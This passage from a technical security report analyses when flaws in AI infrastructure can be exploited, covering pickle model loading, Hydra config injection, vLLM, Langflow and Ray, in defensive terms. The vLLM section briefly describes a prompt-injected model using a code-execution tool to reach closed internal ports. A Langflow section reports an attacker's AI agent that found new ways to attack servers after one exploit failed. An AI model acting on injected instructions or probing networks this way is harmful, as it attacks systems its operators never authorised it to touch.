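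Severity scores can't capture these differences. MITRE's *PyTorch* (2025), the official CVE record for the April flaw, scores it as needing no user action, while OSV's entry for the January flaw scores it as needing user action because the attacker must convince somebody to load a file. Both attacks use a malicious file, and whether a person has to act depends on the deployment. An upload service loads the file automatically, while a researcher downloads one by hand.

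A default setting can also give users control over what a server loads without the operator intending it. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a server for running models, warns that by default users can register models from any web address. To make sure the server loads only the company's own models, the operator has to restrict the list of allowed addresses. An inference server that decodes arrays of numbers sent by its users can give them similar control without any model upload.

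### What safer formats remove

One way to avoid these flaws is to stop using pickle for models. Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only weights and descriptive metadata, with no instructions to carry out, so an attacker has nowhere to name a dangerous function. If the hosting company accepted only safetensors files and never passed an upload to torch.load, neither PyTorch flaw would affect it. This would be a much stronger defence than a list of permitted functions.

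It helps only those who use it, and recent figures on how many do are mixed. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

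The 45% figure from 2025 covers popular repositories of any age, including those that keep an old pickle file beside a safetensors copy, while the 9% figure from 2026 covers only new ones, so the difference doesn't show a fall of that size in little more than a year. More likely, most new models use safer formats and old ones remain in circulation. Hugging Face has a tool that offers repository owners a converted copy of their model, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of the tool's proposals. A company that built its system a few years ago may well still depend on a pickle file.

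Changing the format of the weights also doesn't change anything else a loader reads. A program needs a description of the kind of model the weights belong to, so models usually come with configuration files. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that treated such descriptions almost like code.

| Library | Where the attacker's text would sit | CVE | Fix |
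|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for developing models | The configuration file packed with the weights | CVE-2025-23304 | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS, Salesforce's library for forecasting models | The configuration file beside the weights | CVE-2026-22584 | July 2025 |
| FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss institute EPFL | The metadata inside the safetensors file, or a configuration file beside it | None listed | June 2025 |

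All three passed the configuration to Hydra, a library maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from configurations. The developers evidently expected the configuration to name one of their own classes, but Hydra calls any function the configuration names. A malicious configuration could therefore run code, as a malicious pickle file does.

Uni2TS and FlexTok were vulnerable even though they work only with safetensors, which kept code out of the weights. An attacker could also exploit NeMo without defeating PyTorch's restricted mode, because the library acts on the configuration before it starts building the model. The fixes for all three libraries limit which classes or modules a configuration can name. Hydra's developers instead wrote a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 considers it easy to evade, and Hydra's documentation warns against relying on it.

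Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws by December 2025. Its parent company has a commercial interest because it sells a product that detects them, but the suppliers confirmed the problem by changing their code. Unit 42 also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, of which almost 50 use Hydra. Those libraries may not be vulnerable, since a library can use Hydra safely.

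The same kind of mistake has since turned up in transformers, a far more widely used library. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, which let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had told the library not to trust code from the model's repository. It affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only if the kernels package is also installed. Version 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026. A company with an affected version should therefore first check whether kernels is installed, and check again whenever it rebuilds the system.

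Two older flaws show other risks that remain. Many models come with a chat template, a piece of text containing simple commands that arrange a conversation in the layout the model expects. A program that carries out these commands without restriction can end up running an attacker's code. CVE-2024-2952 is a chat-template flaw in LiteLLM, a library that gives applications one interface to many models. CVE-2024-41130 is a flaw in parsing GGUF, another format that stores data rather than instructions. A parser has to work out from the file how much data to expect and where to find it, and if it handles a malformed file badly, it can crash or corrupt memory. The retailer's old image decoder had the same sort of fault in handling photographs, which are also data.

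Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, give an idea of the proportions. Of 529 vulnerabilities in software for language models, they attribute 54 to mishandled resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. Unsafe loading of model files was the most common type among the 54. So safetensors addresses the largest part of the problem, but a company that has switched to it still can't treat a stranger's model as harmless data. (Nor does any format help with weights that load safely and then behave badly.)

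### Evidence that an attacker cannot control the file

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that the flaw affects none of the company's currently supported products, and that this assessment may change. It doesn't give a reason, so customers can't tell what would change the assessment. For a model file, a useful reason would explain where the file comes from, how the system checks that it hasn't been altered, and what the loading process could do if a malicious file were loaded anyway.

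Provenance is the record of who made a file and how it reached the deployment. It is strongest when a company trained the model itself. With a public model, it depends on the publisher's account and on everyone who can change the repository. The Hacker News' *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reported that the security company HiddenLayer had found that a malicious model submitted for conversion could take over Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service, which could then propose changes to any repository on the platform. A repository owner who accepted such a change would have believed it came from the conversion service, which is meant to make models safer.

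Users can also easily lose track of who made a model when they replace it with an improved variant. Developers, often unaffiliated with any known institution, constantly publish smaller or specially trained versions of well-known models. Unit 42 points out that an attacker could do the same, and the famous name in the title would not show who made the file.

Pinning means accepting only one exact version, usually identified by its hash. It would protect the rival shop if a publisher's account were stolen next month, but not if the file was already malicious when the shop recorded the hash, since the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. The pin has to cover the configuration and chat template as well as the weights, or an attacker could use a flaw like the one in Uni2TS without changing the weights' hash. The protection can lapse if a developer updates the hash to get a better model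 without inspecting the new file, or if the system checks the file on download but later loads it from a shared disk that other people can write to.

Companies may also rely on a scan of the file, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%). People who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them. Scanners also miss attacks. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the team chose the test set, and an attacker who can run the scanner can keep changing a file until it passes.

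Isolation is different because a sandbox doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the file. It falls under the fifth condition, whether a defence blocks the effect, so a VEX author who cites a sandbox as proof that the input is trustworthy has given the wrong reason. Isolation is still the most important safeguard for the hosting company, which can't use provenance or pinning on files it accepts from strangers.

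One sound arrangement is to load each uploaded pickle file in its own disposable sandbox and pass only the weights, in safetensors form, to the main server, so that the server never opens the pickle file. The server must still treat what it receives as untrusted, because a malicious file may have taken over the process that wrote it. The hijacked conversion service shows why the sandboxed process should handle only one customer's file and hold no credentials.

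How well isolation limits the damage from a malicious model file depends on how the container (a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine) is set up and what privileges the loading process has. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe warns that loading an untrusted model archive inside a container does not guarantee isolation. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes unsafe loading of saved models in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems, where an attacker's code could run with root privileges (full administrative control). If the hosting company's loader runs as root in a container that shares a disk with other customers' models, one malicious upload could replace those models.

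## vLLM: flaws that depend on which features are switched on

vLLM is an open-source inference server, a program that runs a model and answers requests. Many companies use it, and *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor OX Security, puts its downloads at more than 3 million a month. vLLM has many optional features, such as accepting images and video, spreading a model over several machines, and taking input that a client has already turned into numbers. Each feature has its own code, and a flaw in that code may not matter to a company that never uses the feature.

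### Three flaws and the features they need

CVE-2025-32444 affects only vLLM servers that use Mooncake, a system that moves a model's intermediate results between machines so that one machine can process a prompt and another can write the answer. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), a copy of the vLLM project's own advisory, reports that vLLM's Mooncake integration decoded incoming messages with pickle, a format that can run code when a program reads it. The integration also accepted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces.

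CVE-2025-62164 concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts text into before processing it. vLLM lets a client send embeddings instead of text. According to the project's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) reproduces, the server loaded embeddings using torch.load's restricted mode but didn't check that they were well formed. Malformed embeddings can make the server write outside the memory set aside for them, which can crash it and might let an attacker run code.

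CVE-2026-22778 affects only vLLM deployments that serve a video model. The advisory text in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains that an attacker can combine two weaknesses to run commands by getting the server to open a malicious video. vLLM's error message for an invalid image disclosed a memory address, which helps an attacker get past a standard protection, and a video decoder that vLLM relied on could write outside its memory.

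| Flaw | Affected versions | Feature it needs | Severity in the project's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooncake flaw (CVE-2025-32444) | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | The Mooncake integration | 10.0 |
| Embeddings flaw (CVE-2025-62164) | 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 | Embeddings supplied by users | 8.8 |
| Video flaw (CVE-2026-22778) | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | A model that accepts video | 9.8 |

An administrator can usually tell which features are on from the command that starts the server, but this check seems unreliable for the embeddings flaw. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a flag turns the feature on, and administrators should set it only for trusted users. The documentation for an affected version showed the flag in an example without stating that the feature needed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), a later record, describes the first fix as merely disabling the feature by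 default. Affected servers therefore seem to have decoded embeddings whether or not the flag was set, so its absence from the startup command would not have shown that a server was unaffected.

### Who can exploit them in four deployments

The next table shows how the three flaws affect four deployments. No version of vLLM contains all three, so each column assumes a version with that column's flaw. "Internal" means only machines on the company's network can connect, and "public" means strangers can send requests to vLLM itself. The multi-node deployment runs a text model.

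| Deployment | Mooncake flaw | Embeddings flaw | Video flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, internal | Not exploitable, Mooncake is off | Exploitable by an employee or intruder who can send API requests | Not exploitable, no video model |
| Text only, public | Not exploitable, Mooncake is off | Exploitable by anyone who can send API requests | Not exploitable, no video model |
| Public, with video input | Not exploitable, Mooncake is off | Exploitable by anyone who can send API requests | Exploitable by anyone who can connect, even without an API key |
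| Multi-node with Mooncake | Exploitable by anyone who can connect to the Mooncake ports | Exploitable by anyone who can send API requests | Not exploitable, no video model |

The embeddings flaw appears in every row because the affected versions accepted more than text, even when the operator intended a text-only deployment.

The video column mentions API keys because they protect less than operators might expect. A default installation requires no login, and setting a key protects only some of the server's routes. vLLM's administrator guide, *Security*, lists the routes that stay open. One of them, provided for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, gives access to the same model functions as the protected routes. The advisory for the video flaw confirms that an attacker can use this route without a key.

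The same gap may explain a disagreement over the embeddings flaw. The project scored the flaw as requiring some privileges to exploit, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the vulnerable path as unauthenticated. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that forwards only approved kinds of request.

The furniture retailer's assistant doesn't quite fit any row. Its customers never contact vLLM directly, because the orchestration framework builds each request from their text and photographs. Customers can't send embeddings or videos, so they can't exploit any of the three flaws, although an intruder on the retailer's network might be able to exploit the embeddings flaw.

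If the assistant showed customers vLLM's error messages, a damaged photograph could disclose a memory address. The project counts such a deployment as unaffected by the video flaw because it has no video model. But NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes the vulnerability as the address leak, which an attacker can chain with the decoder flaw, and the scanning service Pentest-Tools labels it "Information Disclosure" in *vLLM 0.8.3*. The retailer's VEX statement should say that it rules out only code execution, and should address the leak separately.

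Who could attack the Mooncake deployment depends on who can reach its internal network. vLLM's *Security Guide* describes all traffic between machines as insecure by default and tells administrators to isolate it. The guide gave the same instruction in the release that fixed the Mooncake flaw, so isolation is still necessary after the upgrade. Isolation can also fail even when the firewall rules look correct. vLLM can connect a model to a tool that runs Python code in a container, and by default that container may be able to reach the internal network. Somebody who controls the model through prompt injection could then use the tool to contact ports that are closed to outsiders.

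It is easier to check whether a flaw that depends on a feature is exploitable when administrators must enable that feature explicitly. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a model-serving system that can run vLLM, accepts images, audio and video only if the administrator sets a flag. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* calls this a security feature, and a multimodal worker without the flag fails at startup. An auditor can therefore tell whether these inputs are enabled by checking for the flag.

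### The decoder inside OpenCV

vLLM doesn't decode video itself. It passes the file to OpenCV, a computer-vision library that Python programs can call but whose main code is compiled C++. OpenCV in turn uses FFmpeg, a video toolkit written mostly in C, which chooses a decoder to suit the file. The memory flaw is in the decoding of JPEG 2000, an image format that can also hold the frames of a video.

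The project's advisory places the flaw in FFmpeg 5.1.x, a copy of which comes inside the OpenCV package. So the flaw is in native code (code compiled for the processor) bundled inside another package, two steps away from vLLM. (The advisory also names a separate JPEG 2000 library, libopenjp2, as the decoder, which leaves some doubt about which C library contains the mistake. It is native code either way.)

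A call graph of the Python code ends where vLLM calls OpenCV's function for opening a video. Everything after that happens in compiled code, and the choice of decoder depends on the file's contents, which aren't known when the analysis runs. A tool that treats everything behind the call as reachable will flag every program that opens a video with OpenCV, while a tool that stops at the call will miss the decoder. A more precise tool would need to join the Python graph to a second graph of OpenCV and FFmpeg, and would still have to over-approximate which decoders an untrusted file might trigger.

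Pip records that OpenCV is installed but not the copy of FFmpeg bundled inside it, because FFmpeg isn't a Python package. An SBOM made from pip's records will therefore list OpenCV and omit FFmpeg. The operating system may list its own FFmpeg, and an administrator could update that copy, see a current version number and still be running the old decoder inside OpenCV. Finding the bundled copy requires inspecting the package's compiled files or having OpenCV print its build details.

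A scanner will still raise an alert for vLLM, because the vLLM project published its own advisory. But OSV's entry lists only the vllm package as affected. Suppose the retailer also has a program that uses OpenCV to make previews of customers' videos. That program may contain the same decoder and take files from the same strangers, but this entry will never match it.

vLLM can reach native code through EPS files, an old graphics format, as well as through video. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* includes another advisory about untrusted EPS files, which could let an attacker run code through the separate program Ghostscript.

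### A changed default in PyTorch

vLLM accepted embeddings from users before the embeddings flaw existed. vLLM's documentation for version 0.9.2 already describes the feature, yet the first affected version is 0.10.2. The project's advisory attributes the flaw to PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to load the arrays.

The arrays at issue are sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions. If a position lies outside the array, a program that expands the tensor to its full size will write to the wrong place in memory. PyTorch can check the positions first, but according to the advisory, PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped doing so by default when loading a file. vLLM had relied on that default without explicitly turning the check on, so its unchanged code became exploitable when PyTorch changed. vLLM 0.10.2 is probably the first affected version because it was the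 first to use PyTorch 2.8.0.

The history of the default is less clear than the advisory suggests. PyTorch's *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* confirms that the checks are off unless a programmer turns them on, but so does PyTorch's documentation for version 2.2. Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, a copy of the project's follow-up advisory, dates the default to about version 2.0. However, in *Unable to load sparse tensor*, an undated thread on PyTorch's forum, a user got an error about an impossible position when loading a well-formed sparse tensor. The reply treated the error as a bug in PyTorch, but the message suggests that the user's version checked positions on loading. These accounts are compatible if older versions always checked sparse tensors on loading, whatever the general setting, and 2.8.0 made loading follow that setting.

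A vLLM developer could easily have overlooked the change, because PyTorch's release notes for 2.8.0 don't list it among the changes that might break existing programs. Reviewing vLLM's own code wouldn't have helped either, since the code that loaded the embeddings didn't need to change for the flaw to appear. A reachability result for an AI system is therefore valid only for the exact library versions the analyst examined. An administrator who installed a newer PyTorch with an older vLLM could in principle create the flaw in a vLLM version that the advisory treats as safe.

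The repair took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 turned the feature off by default, which protected everyone who didn't need it. Anyone who turned it back on remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0, which according to NVD's later record is the first to include the missing check. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a way round the check. The check relies on a PyTorch setting that applies to the whole running program, so requests handled at the same time can interfere with one another and let a malformed tensor through. Versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to 0.26.0 are affected, again only with the feature on.

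Red Hat lists Red Hat AI Inference Server as affected by the second of these CVEs, but Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI 3 and OpenShift AI as not affected. NVD's record reproduces these assessments but, like Red Hat's page on the PyTorch flaw, gives no reasons.

### What the severity scores assume

The scores in the first table come from CVSS, a standard formula based on how an attacker reaches a flaw, what privileges the attack requires and how much damage it does. If a flaw needs a particular configuration, scorers using CVSS must assume that the system has it. The Mooncake flaw therefore gets the maximum score of 10.0, even though it doesn't affect servers without Mooncake.

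The scores therefore can't be used to rank the four deployments. The embeddings flaw has the lowest score of the three, but it is the only one an attacker can exploit in all four deployments. A team that runs the public text-only server and handles its alerts in order of score would deal with two flaws that are harmless there before reaching the embeddings flaw.

Scorers also make different assumptions about similar flaws. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) gives 9.0 to an earlier flaw in the same Mooncake integration, on the assumption that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and has some privileges. The later flaw's score of 10.0, published about six weeks afterwards, is based on an attacker anywhere on the internet with no privileges. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives the later flaw 9.8, because its scorer didn't count damage beyond vLLM itself.

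A flaw's severity score doesn't depend on how many vLLM servers use the affected feature. The flaw in OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025) scores 9.8, though it exists only with one method of moving data between machines and only with vLLM's older engine, V0. Another multi-machine flaw, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), scores 8.0, though it also needs V0, which has been off by default since vLLM 0.8.0, and vLLM's maintainers don't expect the setup to be common.

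A company can recalculate a CVSS score for its own environment. But to do that for the Mooncake flaw, it has to find out whether Mooncake is on and who can connect to it, which is enough to determine whether the flaw is exploitable without the score.

CVE records may carry a second assessment that is more useful for deciding how fast to act. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) shows no known exploitation of the video flaw on 3 February 2026, the day after publication, but rates the attack as automatable. That rating is a good reason to upgrade the public video server the same day. It is irrelevant to the text-only server, which has no video model to attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the embeddings flaw as not automatable.

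### The cost of always upgrading

A company could skip this analysis and install every new version of vLLM. The analysis can be wrong, as the missing flag shows, and a current version protects people who have forgotten which features they turned on. But an inference server is harder to upgrade than a single library because vLLM, PyTorch, NVIDIA's CUDA software and the graphics cards must all work together.

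PyTorch 2.8.0, for example, dropped three older generations of NVIDIA cards (Maxwell, Pascal and Volta) from its builds for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the default build has since moved to CUDA 13.0, which doesn't support Maxwell or Pascal. Owners of such cards can still get a build for CUDA 12.6, but they have to check that the new vLLM runs on it. Any operator should also test that the model's answers, speed and memory use are still acceptable, and then restart the service, which can take a while with a large model on several machines.

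The team will have to do this work often. Ecosyste.ms lists six vLLM advisories from about two days, with severities from low to high. If the team makes an emergency upgrade for each one, it will either do little else or start skipping the tests.

New versions can also bring new flaws. A company that upgraded from 0.10.1 to 0.10.2 got the embeddings flaw. A company that served a video model and upgraded from 0.8.2 to 0.8.5 to remove the Mooncake flaw got the video flaw. If it had never used Mooncake, the upgrade left it worse off.

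A sensible operator still upgrades on a regular schedule and uses this analysis to decide which flaws to fix sooner. The public video server needs version 0.14.1 or later immediately, or must stop accepting video until it is upgraded. An internal text server on 0.11.1 can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, provided nobody replaces its model with one that accepts video before then.

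## Langflow and Ray: how network exposure decides

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and other workflows by connecting components, such as prompts, models and database searches, in a diagram called a flow. A flow's definition includes the Python code of its components, so a Langflow server runs code from flow definitions as part of its normal operation. The server usually also holds the API keys and passwords for the models and databases its flows use.

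Whether an attacker could exploit the vLLM flaws depended largely on which features the operator had switched on. Several of the worst Langflow flaws require little more than a network connection to the server, and many operators expose their servers this way without planning to. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report by a security company, describes Langflow servers that start as internal prototypes and later get a public internet address.

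### A public endpoint that ran its callers' code

The owner of a Langflow flow can publish it for people who have no account, as a shop would with a chatbot. Langflow therefore has an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) that prepares public flows to run and requires no login. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory for CVE-2026-33017, explains that this endpoint also accepted a flow definition from the caller. If the caller sent one, the server used it instead of the stored flow and ran the Python code in it without a sandbox.

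Aviral Srivastava found the flaw while studying how Langflow's developers had fixed an earlier one, CVE-2025-3248, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The earlier flaw let callers run code through a different endpoint, and the developers fixed it by requiring a login. Srivastava, quoted by The Hacker News, pointed out that requiring a login on the new endpoint would break public flows. So the endpoint had to stay open to users who hadn't logged in but stop accepting their flow definitions.

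An attacker needs a server with at least one public flow and that flow's ID, which often appears in shared links. On a server with Langflow's default settings at the time, the attacker could meet both requirements by creating a public flow, because automatic login was on and gave every visitor superuser rights without a password.

The flaw probably added little risk on such a server, because a visitor with superuser rights could presumably put code into a flow and run it normally, without the faulty endpoint. An operator who fixed CVE-2026-33017 but left automatic login on would clear the alert and still have an open server. A company that upgrades PyTorch but loads strangers' pickle files without restriction has a similar problem. The flaw mattered most to operators who had turned automatic login off and then used the feature for publishing flows as intended.

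Upgrading was also complicated. The advisory listed versions up to 1.8.1 as affected, while NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) extends the range to 1.8.2, so a scanner using the advisory's range would have missed a vulnerable server running 1.8.2. In the first days, the only fixed version The Hacker News reported was a development version. Anyone unwilling to run it had to turn off public flows or restrict who could connect.

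### The first twenty hours

GitHub published the advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers with several cloud providers. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attempt to exploit one to 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after publication. The earliest requests only tested whether the attack worked. About five hours later, an attacker was copying the decoy's environment variables, where operators commonly keep API keys and database passwords.

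Sysdig counted attacks on decoys from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, but there were probably fewer than six attackers. Four of the addresses sent nearly identical requests, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. Because the targets were decoys, the attacks don't show how many real companies lost data.

OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, contains a complete working example of the exploit, which the attackers may have adapted. Sysdig reports that no public exploit code existed when the attacks began and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description alone, but this is true only in the sense that Sysdig found no separate exploit on GitHub. The episode is good evidence that attackers can start using an exploit in under a day, and operators have to plan for that. Because a working example was available, the episode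 is only weak evidence that attackers can work out an exploit from a description that quickly.

### Same version, different exposure

Suppose the furniture retailer had built its assistant in Langflow 1.8.1, with automatic login off, and published it as a public flow. If customers' browsers connect directly to the Langflow server, any customer can find the flow's ID and exploit CVE-2026-33017. If the retailer's own web application receives the messages and passes only their text to Langflow over an internal network, customers cannot submit a flow definition, so an attacker would first have to get into the internal network.

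Both arrangements use the same Langflow version, flow and settings, so an analyst with only the source code and the configuration file could not tell them apart.

A restrictive configuration stopped at least one real attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker in China who used an AI agent running on a DeepSeek model to find and attack servers on the internet. The agent tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017 on one target, but the target's configuration prevented it. The agent then researched other ways in on its own, including flaws in n8n, another workflow tool.

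CVE-2026-19286, another Langflow flaw, also lets strangers run code, but under narrower conditions. The attack goes through the endpoint for Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets AI agents built by different companies call one another. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report on an advisory that IBM issued in August, it works only if A2A is on and the operator has published an agent flow that requires no authentication. An operator who has never used A2A can dismiss the flaw after confirming that A2A is off, even if the server is on the public internet. An operator who offers agents to partners over A2A can dismiss it only if every published agent flow requires authentication, and has to check again whenever a colleague publishes another.

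Other Langflow flaws require an account. CVE-2026-55255 let any logged-in user run another user's flow by giving its ID. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) quotes Sysdig's view that on a server with a single owner, this gives an attacker nothing that CVE-2026-33017 doesn't. On a service shared by many customers, CVE-2026-55255 can be the more useful flaw to an attacker. If the provider runs each customer's code in its own sandbox, an attacker who exploits CVE-2026-33017 stays inside one sandbox, but one who exploits CVE-2026-55255 can bypass the sandboxes by making the service run the victim's flow with the victim's passwords.

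If automatic login gives every visitor an account, anyone who can connect may be able to exploit a flaw that requires authentication.

Suppliers don't always publish enough to show whether a given deployment is exploitable. On 28 October 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed two critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account and that affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One is an authentication bypass, CVE-2026-93680. The Metasploit Framework, a public collection of attack tools, already has a module that uses it to list the tools a server offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the module's author tested it with automatic login on, and IBM doesn't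 say in its bulletin whether turning that setting off protects a server.

An operator who can't tell whether a setting helps has to assume it doesn't. Version 1.13.0 fixes the flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Langflow's code had long included a warning that the setting "should only be used in development environments". Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still has the flaws, so an operator who chose it as the smaller upgrade would remain vulnerable.

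### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads work such as training or running a model over a cluster of machines. Users submit a program as a job, and Ray runs it on whatever machines are free. CVE-2023-48022, published in late 2023, describes how anyone who could connect to the job interface could submit a program without logging in. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the CVE record is labeled "disputed". Anyscale, the company behind Ray, said the report was irrelevant because Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network.

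Anyscale's argument has some merit. Ray is designed to run other people's programs, much as Langflow is designed to run flow definitions, and a code fix would not change that. A password would add little on a network where every user is already allowed to run any program on the cluster. PyTorch's developers reason the same way about malicious pickle files, and the CVE Program's rule on products that can be used securely also lends the argument some support.

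The case against Anyscale rests on how people install software in practice. A data scientist who rents a few machines may open a port to see the dashboard from home, without realising that the same port accepts jobs from strangers. Few company networks are as trustworthy as Ray's design requires. An attacker with one stolen laptop or one compromised web application inside the network could take over the cluster. Wang and colleagues describe a related weakness in Ray 2.9.1, in which the cluster and its users' machines sent each other pickle data, so a compromised cluster could attack the computers of developers who connected to it.

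Reported attacks on Ray support the critics. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, before the CVE was published. They stole passwords and used the clusters' graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also criticized some scanners for leaving out the CVE because it was disputed, which meant that companies with an exposed cluster might never have received an alert. In November 2025, it described a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to search for others to attack.

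Ray's developers have since addressed some of the criticism. Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. In late 2025, Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication, which requires users to provide a secret value before they can submit work. The developers left it off by default, so upgrading alone did not protect an exposed cluster.

The dispute over who should fix the problem and whether it deserves a CVE hardly matters to someone judging a deployment. Outsiders can exploit a Ray cluster if it accepts jobs from them, but not if only authorised users can contact it, regardless of whether Anyscale calls this a flaw. The "disputed" label should never lead a scanner to drop the alert, because it doesn't describe the cluster's network.

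(The dispute does matter for VEX. A supplier that sells a product with Ray inside usually can't state that an adversary cannot control the input, because the customer decides which network the product sits on.)

### How many servers are exposed

The 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied come from 77 open-source projects for language models. Slightly over half (50.3%) are in the application layer, which includes agent frameworks and user interfaces. Most (81.5%) are kinds that any web software can have, such as missing access control. The team also tried to measure how many servers on the internet contain the vulnerabilities.

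The researchers selected 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 projects. For each project they wrote a fingerprint, such as the title of its login page, and searched for it in FOFA, a search engine for services connected to the internet. FOFA returned 353,211 services, of which 63,243 answered when the researchers contacted them. They then identified the version each service was running and compared it with the affected versions in the advisories. They matched 28,870 services, or 45.6% of those that answered, to at least one vulnerability.

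This is the same kind of comparison that a dependency scanner makes, except that every service counted had responded over the public internet, so the figure reflects exposure as well as presence. But the team didn't try to exploit anything. They couldn't see whether the feature a flaw needs was turned on, and some flaws that work remotely still require an account. Some of the servers may also have been decoys like Sysdig's, built to look vulnerable. The 45.6% is best read as an estimate of the share of exposed services that need a closer look.

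The figure also mostly reflects three projects. Ollama, which runs models, and Open WebUI and Dify, which provide interfaces and workflows, account for 91.6% of the matched services.

Wang and colleagues counted each combination of one service and one vulnerability as a pair. They found 133,411 pairs, or about 4.6 for each matched service, and linked 81,294 of them to specific harms. Their percentages for consequences are shares of those 81,294 pairs rather than of all pairs.

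| Possible harm | Pairs | Share of the 81,294 | Share of all 133,411 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model files | 28,862 | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| Theft or alteration of sensitive datasets | 14,731 | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| Loss or misuse of graphics processors | 17,180 | 21.1% | 12.9% |

One pair can appear in several rows. The team read reports and assigned the harms that each vulnerability could cause, so no row counts thefts that took place.

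The scan's results for Langflow show how quickly a version match goes out of date. The team found 987 live Langflow servers and matched at most 40 of them to a vulnerability. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 later listed every earlier release as affected, which included the versions on all 987 servers, although the servers were no more exposed than before. The full list of 987 was therefore a better guide than the 40 matches to which companies the next Langflow flaw would put at risk.

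### What "not exploited so far" is worth

Security teams get more alerts than they can handle, so many start with flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Their main reference is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws with evidence of real attacks and gives US federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. On 30 October 2026, it contained six Langflow flaws. The table covers four of them and two other flaws that attackers have tried to exploit.

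| Langflow flaw | First reported attack | CISA listing | Time agencies had to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | By 5 May 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 21 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 14 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 3 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | By 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 days |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 19 August 2026 | Not listed | None |
| CVE-2026-0768 | By 1 September 2026 | Apparently not listed | None |

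CISA's deadlines for these flaws have become much shorter, but they are counted from the day CISA adds the flaw. Attackers had been exploiting CVE-2026-33017 for a week before CISA added it, and CVE-2026-55255 for 12 days. An agency that took all the time allowed would have been exposed to the first flaw for 21 days after the attacks began and to the second for 15.

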